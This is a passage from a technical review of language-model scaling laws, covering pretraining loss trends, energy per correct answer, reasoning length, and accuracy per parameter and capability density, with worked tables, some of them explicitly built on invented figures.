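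The energy required rises even faster when reductions in loss are measured in nats. Starting from a loss of 2.157, the first reduction of 0.1 multiplies the energy by 7, the second multiplies it by another 21, and a third would multiply it by about 1,200 more, because it would bring the loss close to E. The last factor is unreliable because E is an estimate, and changing it by a few hundredths of a nat would change the factor enormously.

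Other ways to reach the same loss use somewhat more training energy. To get from 2.157 to 2.082, a developer could keep the model at 8 billion parameters and train it on five times as much text, which would take five times the energy instead of four. Enlarging only the model, to 40 billion parameters, would also take about five times the energy, and the larger model would use about four times as much energy as the smaller one to generate each token. However, more text cannot lower the 8-billion-parameter model's loss below 1.99, because its size term stays at 0.173.

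### One formula per training recipe

A developer who changes the training text, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) or the model's design needs new constants. Schaipp fitted an extended version of the formula, which also includes batch size, to two collections of training runs and got very different values of E, A and α. For one collection, E was near zero, which would mean that a large enough model could predict text perfectly. Schaipp suspects differences in training set-up, such as an optimiser setting that changed for the larger models in one collection.

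New recipes seem to change the multipliers more than the exponents. Liu and Gore cite Muon, a newer optimiser that speeds up training by a roughly constant factor at every scale. If a better recipe lowers both A and B by 10%, the reducible loss falls by 10% at every size, and a developer can reach the same loss with 45% less compute, which saves energy.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) tested how well the formula predicts larger runs under a single recipe. It refitted the formula to several published collections of runs, leaving out the 10% that used the most compute. Predictions for those runs were typically off by 2.3% on the Chinchilla data and 2.2% on Farseer. The formula qualifies as a scaling law if the standard is predicting runs left out of the fit. But a 2.3% error is larger than the gain from doubling the size of an 8-billion-parameter model at fixed D. The formula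 is therefore better at forecasting a trend than at choosing between two similar plans, unless most of the error affects both plans equally.

Errors rose to about 9% on a collection in which models saw the same text repeatedly. The formula treats every token as new, so it cannot represent overfitting, where a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Its predicted loss also goes to infinity as D approaches zero, whereas a model that has learned nothing and gives equal probability to each of 32,000 tokens has a loss of ln 32,000, or 10.4. Bryant and Liu added an upper limit on loss and an overfitting term, which cut the error to 0.8% on the Chinchilla runs and 6% on the repeated-text runs.

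### From loss to accuracy

A benchmark usually marks each answer right or wrong. Suppose a question has four options and the model picks the one to which it assigns the highest probability. A small model assigns 30% to the correct option and 40% to a wrong one, so it answers incorrectly. A somewhat larger model assigns them 38% and 35%, so it answers correctly. The loss on the correct answer falls only from 1.20 to 0.97 nats, but the score rises from 0 to 1. The loss can also fall without changing the score. If the probability of the correct option rises from 20% to 30% while that of a wrong option rises from 30% to 50%, the model still answers incorrectly.

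Accuracy depends on the probability a model gives the right answer compared with the other options, which loss does not measure. Unlike loss, accuracy also has a lower limit set by guessing and an upper limit of 100%. Guessing gives 25% on four-option questions, so a model can improve at predicting text for a long time before its score rises. Between the two limits, accuracy usually follows an S-shaped curve.

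The following table uses an invented task to show how the shape arises. Loss (L) comes from the Chinchilla formula at 20 tokens per parameter, and accuracy is 25% + 75%/(1 + e^(10 × (L − 2.2))). At a loss of 2.2, the model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and the 10 sets how steep the curve is.

| Parameters | Loss | Accuracy | Gain from the previous size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.44 | 25% | |
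| 1 billion | 2.53 | 28% | 3 points |
| 10 billion | 2.13 | 75% | 47 points |
| 100 billion | 1.96 | 94% | 19 points |
| 1 trillion | 1.88 | 97% | 3 points |

Each row takes a hundred times the compute of the row above. Loss falls by less each time, while the gain in accuracy is small, then large, then small again. A straight line through the two smallest models' scores would have predicted about 30% accuracy at 10 billion parameters. On a harder task, accuracy would reach its midpoint at a lower loss, so the sudden rise would come at a larger size. Averaging many tasks with different midpoints gives a smoother curve. Some abilities may follow a different pattern. Factual recall, for example, seems to grow with the logarithm of N.

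Accuracy rises even more steeply with size on tasks that require several correct steps in a row. If each step is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, a ten-step answer is right 11% of the time. At 90% per step it is right 35% of the time, and at 99% it is right 90% of the time.

### Predicting task scores

Many forecasts of accuracy combine two fitted curves, one relating model size and the amount of training text to loss, and another relating loss to task performance. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues used this method to predict the average error over a set of tasks for models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, based on runs with a twentieth of the compute. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues predicted accuracy on individual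 tasks for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using small models that took 1% of the compute of the larger ones. On four multiple-choice tasks, their predictions were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy.

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predict accuracy directly from training compute instead of predicting loss first, because errors in the two steps can add up. They report that with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in training compute on several common benchmarks. They checked this on models of up to 17 billion parameters. If multiplying compute by some factor halved the distance of log accuracy from zero, repeating that increase would take a model from 50% to 71%, then 84%, then 92%. Predicted accuracy never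 exceeds 100%, and each gain in this example is smaller than the last.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed published data and found that task performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. In the others, the trend bent, jumped, reversed or was too noisy to use. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could also change the trend completely.

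In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues identified a likely reason that accuracy is hard to predict from scale. They traced how multiple-choice scores are calculated, step by step, in five model families. The probability of the correct answer tracked compute well, but the relation weakened once that probability was compared with those of the specific wrong options, and weakened again once the result was scored as right or wrong. A good forecast of accuracy would therefore also have to predict how much probability a model gives each plausible wrong answer.

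The successes and failures in prediction are compatible. Bhagia et al. and Krajewski et al. predicted models built much like the ones they had fitted, on benchmarks where small models already score above chance. Lourie et al. examined a wider mix of tasks and used a stricter standard, counting performance as predictable only if it followed a straight line after a simple transformation. Even a perfectly regular S-curve can fail that standard. If every small model is still guessing on a new task, there is no trend to extend. Bryant and Liu leave task accuracy out of their law and treat it as a separate problem.

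### Pretraining loss since 2022

For years, almost all published loss data came from models far smaller than commercial ones. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's own loss data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed loss as a shared measure for developers who want to agree on safety limits. The data give the log-perplexity (another name for loss) of base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further.

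Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5 for the evaluation group METR. The models were all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which they had not seen in training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break that their fit places in February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Most of the change happened within a few model generations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and that the large drop began with GPT-5.3.

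Under steady growth in compute, the Chinchilla formula instead predicts smaller improvements each year. In the earlier example, if a developer quadrupled compute every year, the loss would fall by 0.074, then 0.058, then 0.045. For improvement to speed up, compute must grow faster, the training recipe must improve, or both. The record does not show which happened, because OpenAI did not publish parameter counts, training tokens or operations alongside it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training operations on the horizontal axis, which would show whether the newer models lie on the old curve or on a lower one.

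*gw's Shortform* (2026), by a forum user called gw, offers an explanation that needs no new law. It argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up. The first model after the break combined two years of accumulated research, on this account, and the next ones used computing power that had been available but needed a working method. The slow decline in loss before 2026 would then be the anomaly, and the low starting rate would explain part of the sevenfold ratio. Anthropic's figures give this some support. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary, METR found a less distinct acceleration at Anthropic, whose loss had kept falling before 2026. The same summary gives a range of four to ten for OpenAI's ratio, depending on how one fits the trend.

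Measurement problems could also distort the results. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so loss per token cannot be compared across such a change without a correction. OpenAI also acknowledges that its set of unseen code is small. Neither problem obviously explains a steep fall among models released within months of one another.

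This record is only weakly linked to what the models can do, which is a more serious limitation for anyone interested in accuracy. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, such as correct solutions to problems. Pretraining loss is measured before that stage, so it cannot reflect the improvement.

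Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling laws paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responds to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he argues that it misses much of what makes models capable, because large-scale reinforcement learning has greatly raised capability scores while hardly changing the loss. He adds that limits on loss alone could push developers to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning.

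Reinforcement learning can shift the S-curve that relates loss to accuracy, so that a model reaches a given accuracy at a higher loss and with fewer parameters. A curve fitted to base models therefore does not apply to the models people use. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they turn additional output tokens into better results, which might explain why capability indices show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Generating more tokens to gain accuracy uses more energy per answer, which neither the parameter count N nor the loss reflects.

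## Energy per correct answer

Energy per correct answer is the energy a model uses per request divided by the fraction of requests it answers correctly. A model that uses little energy per token can still use a lot per correct answer if it writes long answers or gets most of them wrong. Some studies report the inverse, such as accuracy per joule or, in *More Accurate or More Efficient* (2026), correct answers per watt-hour.

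### How a small model can cost more

For short prompts, energy per request is roughly the energy per token times the number of tokens the model writes, so

energy per correct answer = energy per token × tokens per answer ÷ accuracy

In tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3 8B used 0.14 joules per token and Qwen3 32B used 0.52. The answer lengths and accuracies below are invented.

| Model | Energy per token | Tokens per answer | Energy per answer | Accuracy | Energy per correct answer |
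|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.14 J | 4,000 | 560 J | 50% | 1,120 J |
| 32B | 0.52 J | 800 | 416 J | 80% | 520 J |

The smaller model uses about a quarter as much energy per token as the larger model, but more than twice as much per correct answer. If it also wrote 800 tokens, it would use 224 joules per correct answer, less than the larger model.

When answers are the same length, a larger model's higher accuracy rarely makes up for its higher energy use. Under the power law fitted earlier to models on a single H100, a model with ten times the parameters uses about seven times the energy per token. To make up for that, it would have to be about seven times as accurate, which is possible only if the smaller model gets fewer than about one answer in seven right. When a smaller model uses more energy per correct answer, it is usually because its answers are longer.

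Energy per correct answer is also the average energy needed to get a right answer by trying repeatedly, if the attempts are independent and someone can recognise a right answer. Right answers can be recognised when code has to pass tests, but often not when the question is medical. If a model always gets a particular question wrong, repeated attempts won't produce a right answer.

Estimates of energy per correct answer can depend heavily on assumptions about load. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark that estimates energy from the rated power of chips, gives a worked example for the model gpt-oss-120B on a Cerebras chip. At 0.18 joules per token, 2,900 tokens per answer and 78% accuracy, a correct answer takes about 670 joules. The benchmark's headline figure for the same service is 6.2 joules, because that figure is also adjusted for batch size. The figures differ by a factor of more than 100,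 so the studies below are more useful where they measured energy directly.

### The Pareto frontier

Suppose model A scores 60% and uses 1 watt-hour per answer, B scores 70% and uses 2, and C scores 65% and uses 3. B is more accurate than C and uses less energy, so nobody who cares only about those two measures should choose C. A and B make up the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. The choice between them depends on whether ten more points of accuracy are worth twice the energy per answer.

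Yang and Armour measured the frontier for a large set of open models on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science, coding and other skills. They counted a model with reasoning on and the same model with reasoning off as two configurations, and compared configurations within three hardware groups. Only 21 of the 82 configurations were on a frontier. Each of the other 61 used more energy than a configuration that scored at least as well, typically 2.6 to 4.8 times as much. In the most extreme case, Granite 4.2 30B with reasoning scored 77.6 and used 1,307 watt-hours for an average benchmark run, while Gemma 4 26B-A4B without reasoning scored 79.5 and used 49 watt-hours.

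Energy per correct answer varied just as widely among accurate models. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, 29 configurations scored at least 80%. They used from 1.5 watt-hours per correct answer, for gpt-oss-120B on one workstation GPU, to 50 watt-hours, for GLM-4.7 on eight H100s. Differences in hardware explain part of this 33-fold range. Across the benchmarks, energy per correct answer correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.12 to 0.37), so models that used more energy per correct answer were not much more likely to be accurate.

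### Medical questions

Sudhi, Billi and colleagues (2026), in *Tug of Watts*, tested 13 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice medical questions. They ran every model on one A40 GPU, and their energy figures also include estimates for the server's processors and memory. The table shows seven of the models before any training on medical questions. Its last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and energy. The frontier is based on all 13 models.

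| Model | Accuracy | Energy for the test | Energy per correct answer (Llama 3.2 1B = 1) | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 24.9% | 0.015 kWh | 2.0 | no |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.7% | 0.022 kWh | 1.5 | no |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40.7% | 0.012 kWh | 1.0 | yes |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.9% | 0.022 kWh | 1.2 | yes |
| Qwen3 4B | 68.6% | 0.040 kWh | 2.0 | no |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 0.038 kWh | 1.9 | yes |
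| Qwen3 14B | 74.7% | 0.077 kWh | 3.5 | yes |

Accuracy mostly rose with size, but energy use rose less consistently. Llama 3.2 1B used about half as much energy as the smaller Qwen3 0.6B, and Llama 3.1 8B used slightly less than Qwen3 4B. The smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, used slightly more energy per correct answer than Llama 3.1 8B, a model thirty times its size, because only a quarter of its answers were correct.

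In the Qwen3 family, energy grew 3.5-fold from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, or roughly as the parameter count to the power 0.4. The fixed power of the server's processors and memory probably accounts for some of this slow growth.

Sudhi and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on medical data and repeated the test. Moving from the fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B to the 4B version raised accuracy by 12 percentage points and energy use by 0.018 kilowatt-hours. Moving from 8B to 14B raised accuracy by 4 percentage points, to 81%, and energy use by 0.025 kilowatt-hours. These figures exclude the energy used for fine-tuning, which a developer would have to spread over the model's later use.

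A frontier does not measure how close the other models came to it. Qwen3 4B is off the frontier because Llama 3.1 8B was one point more accurate and used 5% less energy, although the accuracy figures have margins of error of about three points. Sudhi and colleagues therefore also rescaled accuracy and energy to run from 0 to 1 and rated each model by its distance from the ideal of highest accuracy and lowest energy. Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B both received the second-highest of five grades. The fine-tuned Qwen3 14B, the most accurate model in the study, was graded "weak". The rating gives energy and accuracy equal weight, which is hard to justify for medical questions.

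### Code and text classification

*Smart but Costly* (Mehditabar, Mastropaolo and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy and energy use of 22 open code models with up to 9 billion parameters. On 150 programming problems, the most accurate model, Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct, also used little energy, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is the highest energy use in the group and 1 the lowest. Yi-Coder-9B, which is about the same size, used the most energy and was much less accurate. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B was less accurate and used more energy than the 1.5B and 3B versions.

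The pattern did not hold when the same models described what a piece of code does. The most accurate model on this task, an 8-billion-parameter Granite model, scored only 0.14 for energy.

Mehditabar and colleagues found no significant effect of size on their combined ratings. This is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because low energy use raises the ratings of small models and accuracy raises those of large ones, so the two effects could cancel out. The test also compared only 22 models in three size groups.

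Zschache and Hartwig (2025), in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, compared methods for sorting public comments on a German nuclear waste site into 14 topics. The most accurate was a simple linear classifier that used text representations from a pretrained model with 278 million parameters, and it used less energy than any of the large language models. Qwen 2.5 7B used a seventh of the energy of Qwen 2.5 72B, and its accuracy was 7 percentage points lower. Reasoning models used the most energy and were less accurate than the other large language models.

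The linear classifier had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on 189 labelled comments, while the language models received only instructions. But many organisations that sort text have labelled examples, so the comparison is realistic for them.

### Reasoning length

A scaling law based only on parameter count cannot predict energy per answer, because models of different sizes write answers of different lengths. Yang and Armour found a 6- to 14-fold range in answer length on each of their three main hardware platforms, even after excluding the tenth of configurations with the shortest answers and the tenth with the longest. Total energy correlated more strongly with the number of tokens generated (0.70 to 0.79) than with the number of active parameters (0.28 to 0.52).

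Many recent models can answer with or without writing out their reasoning, so researchers can vary answer length while keeping the parameters fixed. In 44 such comparisons, turning reasoning on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points. Eight models scored lower with reasoning on. Many of the losses came from answers that reached the length limit unfinished, which Yang and Armour counted as wrong.

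Raising the token limit above 32,000 increased four reasoning models' AIME scores by 7 to 25 points, but multiplied their energy use by up to 6.1. It also moved DeepSeek-V4-Flash from last of the four to first. With the last doubling of the limit, each additional AIME point took 1 watt-hour for one model and 239 watt-hours for another. Late tokens took 2 to 4.9 times as much energy to generate as early ones, partly because batches shrank as the texts grew.

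Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2025), in *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies*, tested whether a small model that reasons step by step can replace a larger one that answers directly. On multiple-choice computer science questions, Llama 3.2 1B scored 38% when it answered directly. Step-by-step prompting raised its score to 43% and increased its energy use 140-fold. Answering directly, Llama 3.1 8B scored 56% and used 1.4 times as much energy as the 1B model did when answering directly. The small model with reasoning therefore used nearly 100 times as much energy as the larger model and was less accurate.

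The ratio is so large because a direct answer was a single token, while the reasoning could take up to 512. Wilhelm and colleagues also processed one request at a time, so each token of reasoning used more energy than it would have in a batch. They did not test the 8-billion-parameter model with step-by-step prompting, so the result doesn't show which model uses less energy to reason.

In *Kinetics*, Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models of different sizes and argued that earlier studies overrated small models by counting arithmetic but not memory reads. In long answers, rereading the KV cache uses more resources than anything else, and small models have large caches for their size. For 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 0.6B needs a cache of 3.5 gigabytes, three times the size of its weights, while Qwen3 32B needs only 8 gigabytes.

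A small model therefore saves proportionally fewer resources as answers get longer. Qwen3 32B has more than 50 times as many parameters as the smaller model. By the formula of Sadhukhan and colleagues, on a B200 with a very short prompt, it uses about nine times the resources for a 500-token answer but less than three times for a 10,000-token one.

On AIME problems, Qwen3 14B needed less estimated chip time than the 4B and 8B versions to reach the same accuracy, even at accuracies below 40%. Sadhukhan and colleagues recommend choosing a model of about 14 billion parameters before using longer reasoning or repeated attempts. For another model family, the threshold was 7 billion. Their estimate combines arithmetic and memory reads and is not a measurement of energy. It also assumes batches so large that reading the weights adds almost no chip time, which favours large models.

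### An intermediate reasoning budget

Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues used their energy formula to find the reasoning length that gives the most accuracy per joule. They took two models' accuracy on AIME problems from another study and predicted the energy. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Tokens per answer | Accuracy | Energy per answer | Energy per correct answer |
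|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2,048 | 3% | 89 J | 2,980 J |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4,063 | 14% | 299 J | 2,140 J |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11,896 | 46% | 2,265 J | 4,920 J |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2,048 | 2% | 131 J | 6,560 J |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3,515 | 15% | 312 J | 2,080 J |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8,145 | 44% | 1,363 J | 3,100 J |

Accuracy per joule peaks at about 4,000 reasoning tokens for both models. With very short reasoning, both models fail almost every problem, so each correct answer takes a lot of energy. Beyond the peak, energy grows faster than accuracy because later tokens use more energy.

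The table also shows that, at an accuracy of about 45%, the larger model unexpectedly uses 37% less energy per correct answer than the smaller one because it needs about 3,800 fewer tokens. These results are less certain than Yang and Armour's measurements because the formula was fitted to answers of up to 4,096 tokens, and the longest answers here are two to three times that length.

### Agents

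An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running code and checking the results. At each step, the model receives a growing record of what has happened so far. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues applied their formula to Llama 3.1 8B, using the median request to GitHub Copilot's coding agent, which has a prompt of 68,000 tokens and an answer of 247.

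| Request | Reading the prompt | Rereading the KV cache | Rest of decode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 5,000-token prompt | 89 J | 43 J | 6 J | 138 J |
| Agent, 68,000-token prompt | 1,208 J | 574 J | 6 J | 1,788 J |
| Agent, with prompt caching | 89 J | 574 J | 6 J | 669 J |

The agent's request uses 13 times as much energy as the ordinary one. With prompt caching, the server keeps the KV cache from earlier steps and processes only the 5,000 new tokens, which reduces the ratio to 4.8. Caching doesn't reduce the energy used in decoding, because the model must still reread the whole record for each token it writes.

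Both ratios are probably too low for a comparison with everyday chat. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues cite typical chat prompts of 750 to 1,050 tokens and answers of about 100. Their formula gives about 24 joules for such a request, so the agent's request would use 28 times as much energy even with caching. The uncached figure is also likely an underestimate, because the formula leaves out the comparisons between prompt tokens. At this length, those should take about twice as many operations as the formula counts.

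For agents, the natural measure is energy per completed task. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) divides the energy used in all attempts, including failed ones, by the number of tasks completed. Its main measure counts energy from the start of a task to the end, including the energy a chip draws while idle between calls to the model.

### Intelligence per Watt

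Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, proposed dividing accuracy by average power to judge whether models on personal computers could take over work from data centres. They tested more than 20 models with up to 20 billion active parameters on about a million chat and reasoning questions.

Accuracy per watt divides accuracy by power rather than energy, so it can favour slow machines. Suppose a laptop draws 50 watts for 100 seconds to answer a question, and a server draws 500 watts for 5 seconds to give the same answer. The laptop has ten times the accuracy per watt but uses twice the energy, 5,000 joules instead of 2,500. Accuracy per joule is the better measure of energy use, though accuracy per watt is useful for a device that can overheat. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report both.

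They compared each year's best local model and chip, and found that accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. They attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware. The first factor is the rise in accuracy, from 23.2% to 71.3%, and the second matches the fall in average power implied by their figures, from about 293 watts to 171. Accuracy per joule rose more, 18-fold, because the newer model and chip also answered faster.

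Yang and Armour ran old and new models on the same hardware and found no clear trend in energy per point of score for models released between July 2024 and August 2026. Newer models scored higher, but newer reasoning models also used more energy. The sample includes few models from before mid-2025, so it cannot rule out earlier progress. This finding is compatible with the 18-fold gain if much of that gain came from faster chips and from choosing only the best model of each year.

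Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran their main tests with one request at a time, which is realistic for a laptop but not for a data centre. They report that a data-centre chip achieves 11 to 20 times the accuracy per joule when it processes requests in batches of 64 instead of one at a time. They also found that for 88.7% of the questions, at least one of the small local models gave a correct answer. The best single model answered 71.4% correctly.

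The follow-up, *OpenJarvis* (2026), is software for running a personal assistant on one's own devices. In its tests, the best local set-ups came within 3.2 percentage points of the best cloud model, with about one 800th of the fees to AI companies per query. This result doesn't show which option used less electricity, because it compares only fees. In *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (Saad-Falcon and Narayan, 2026), two of the researchers behind Intelligence per Watt argue for running models locally by default and using the cloud only where a task needs it.

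### Why a ratio needs an accuracy floor

An inaccurate system can rank best on energy per correct answer. A program that picks answers at random scores 25% on four-option questions and uses almost no energy, so it has higher accuracy per joule than any language model. In the medical test, Llama 3.2 1B used the least energy per correct answer, although it got 59% of the questions wrong. In the AIME calculation, accuracy per joule peaked where both models failed about 85% of the problems.

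The ratio counts only the electricity wasted on a wrong answer. A wrong answer can also take someone time to check, or do harm if nobody checks it. Mehditabar and colleagues add that a ratio assumes a fixed trade-off between accuracy and energy, so doubling the energy is acceptable only if accuracy doubles as well. If a model's accuracy is already above 50%, replacing it with one that uses twice the energy could then never be justified, even if the new model made no mistakes. For this reason, Yang and Armour keep score and energy separate in their main results.

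Another solution is to compare energy per correct answer only among models that reach a minimum accuracy. In the medical test, Llama 3.2 3B used the least energy per correct answer of the models that scored at least 60%. Of those that scored at least 70%, the fine-tuned Qwen3 4B used the least. It scored 74% and used about twice as much energy per correct answer as Llama 3.2 3B. Only the fine-tuned Qwen3 14B reached 80%, and it used three times as much as Llama 3.2 3B.

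## Accuracy per parameter and capability density

Dividing accuracy by energy can favour a model that gets most answers wrong, and dividing it by parameter count favours such a model even more. In the medical test by Sudhi and colleagues, Gemma 3 270M answered only 24.9% of the questions correctly but had the highest accuracy per parameter of the seven models listed earlier, at 92 percentage points per billion parameters. Qwen3 14B answered 74.7% correctly, or about 5 points per billion.

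### A ratio that has to fall

Accuracy per parameter must eventually fall as a model grows, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% but parameter count has no limit. On a four-option test, a model that starts at the guessing level of 25% can at most quadruple its accuracy. Once it is more than four times its original size, its accuracy per parameter must be lower than at the start, even if every added parameter helps.

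The table applies three measures to the invented task from the section on loss and accuracy, where all the models share one training recipe.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Points per billion parameters | Points gained per added billion | Equivalent size ÷ actual size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 25% | 250 | | 1 |
| 1 billion | 28% | 28 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 10 billion | 75% | 7.5 | 5.2 | 1 |
| 100 billion | 94% | 0.94 | 0.21 | 1 |
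| 1 trillion | 97% | 0.10 | 0.003 | 1 |

Accuracy per parameter falls about 2,600-fold from the top row of the table to the bottom. The marginal gain, in the fourth column, rises and then falls sharply as accuracy nears 100%. Equivalent size is the number of parameters that a model from a chosen reference family would need to get the same score. Here the reference is the family itself, so the ratio of equivalent size to actual size is 1 in every row. The steep falls in accuracy per parameter and marginal gain come from the shape of the accuracy curve, and would appear even if every model were as good as its size allows.

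Researchers draw conclusions from such falls. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025) ranked personal-finance models by rating points per billion parameters. Its own 8-billion-parameter model came first for accuracy by this measure, ahead of models with better absolute ratings, and the paper describes diminishing returns at larger scales. But a 32-billion-parameter model would have needed four times as many rating points to tie. *Position* (2025), which argues for smaller models, infers from shrinking marginal gains that scaling allocates resources inefficiently. That follows only if the extra accuracy is worth less than the resources needed to get it. In the example, anyone who needs 94% accuracy cannot get it from the 10-billion-parameter model.

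The choice of denominator can also decide the ranking. *Compressing Transformer Language Models via Matrix Product Operator Decomposition* (2026) compared a model of 1.02 million parameters with four compressed versions. The full model predicted 52.8% of tokens correctly, compared with 46.8% for a version with 111,000 parameters and 36.8% for the smallest, which has 78,000. Dividing accuracy by the square root of the number of parameters, as the paper does, ranks the 111,000-parameter version first. Dividing by the parameter count would rank the smallest and least accurate version first. The paper uses the square-root ratio only as an informal check and relies on a Pareto frontier for its main comparison.

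In *Information Capacity*, Yuan, Shao and Li (2025) found the same fall with a more refined ratio. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, by giving likely tokens short codes. They divided the bits each model saved per token in this way by the logarithm of its operations per token. Within a series of models, this ratio fell almost linearly as the operations increased. They then subtracted a constant from the savings, 24 bits for mixed text, which made the ratio nearly level within each series.

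Yuan and colleagues chose the constant to make the values level, so the fact that they are level is not evidence that large and small models use their parameters equally well. But a single constant works for several series among the 56 models they tested, which means that within each of those series, every tenfold increase in operations adds a roughly fixed number of bits to the savings.

### Adding training text and power

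Dwyer (2026), in *Revisiting Training Scale*, extended the ratio to training and included electrical power. In simplified form, the measure is

efficiency = K × S × (1/perplexity) ÷ (N × D × W)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so its inverse rises as the loss falls. N is the parameter count, D is the number of training tokens processed, W is the average power of the GPU in watts, S is the chip's benchmark speed and K is a constant. An earlier version of the formula had no power or token term and placed speed in the denominator, so a faster chip would lower the result in that version but raise it in the later one.

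Dwyer trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 500,000, 1 million and 2 million tokens of short stories, with 50 runs for each amount. Every run used the same type of GPU and made three passes through the text. Dwyer then measured perplexity on a prompt after training. Efficiency fell with each increase in text, by far more than chance could explain, while inverse perplexity changed only modestly. Power also rose. Dwyer concludes that training on more text can be an inefficient use of energy even when it improves performance a little.

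The fall in efficiency follows almost entirely from the efficiency formula. Because D is in the denominator, doubling the text lowers the result unless perplexity at least halves, which requires the loss to drop by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. By the Chinchilla formula, doubling the text for a model with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion training tokens lowers the loss by only 0.037 nats. The model's efficiency would drop by 48%, although the extra text is a normal part of training a good model. Repeating the runs 50 times makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this decline.

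The experiment also used far less data than ordinary training, with two million tokens, or about 0.002 per parameter, compared with roughly 20 per parameter for a compute-optimal model. W measures power, not energy, so a run that lasts twice as long at the same wattage has the same W, and only the token count reflects the extra time. A more direct test would compare the energy that different training plans need to reach the same loss.

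*Scaling Down the Scaling Laws*, the October 2026 review also written by Dwyer, found no standard definition of parameter efficiency. It presents the earlier formula as only one option, since other studies report loss, perplexity, accuracy, speed, memory use or training time.

### How capability density works

Capability density avoids the built-in fall in accuracy per parameter by converting a model's score into a size before dividing by its parameter count. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) first trained six reference models of 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They fitted a formula for the models' loss on benchmark answers, with one term for model size and one for the amount of training text. Models this small score close to chance, so the researchers used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve that predicts score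 from loss.

To rate another model, they run the calculation backwards. They use the S-curve to convert the model's score into a loss, then use the loss formula to convert that loss into the number of parameters a reference model would need if trained on 1 trillion tokens. Density is this number divided by the model's actual parameter count. On the invented task above, a reference model needs 10 billion parameters to score 75%. A 4-billion-parameter model with the same score would have a density of 2.5, and a 20-billion-parameter model would have a density of 0.5.

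Xiao and colleagues applied this to 29 open base models, using the benchmarks MMLU (knowledge), BBH (reasoning), MATH, and the coding tests HumanEval and MBPP. Density was below 0.1 for Llama 1, released in February 2023, and about 3 for Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, released in 2024. The highest density on record doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend they named the Densing Law. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months.

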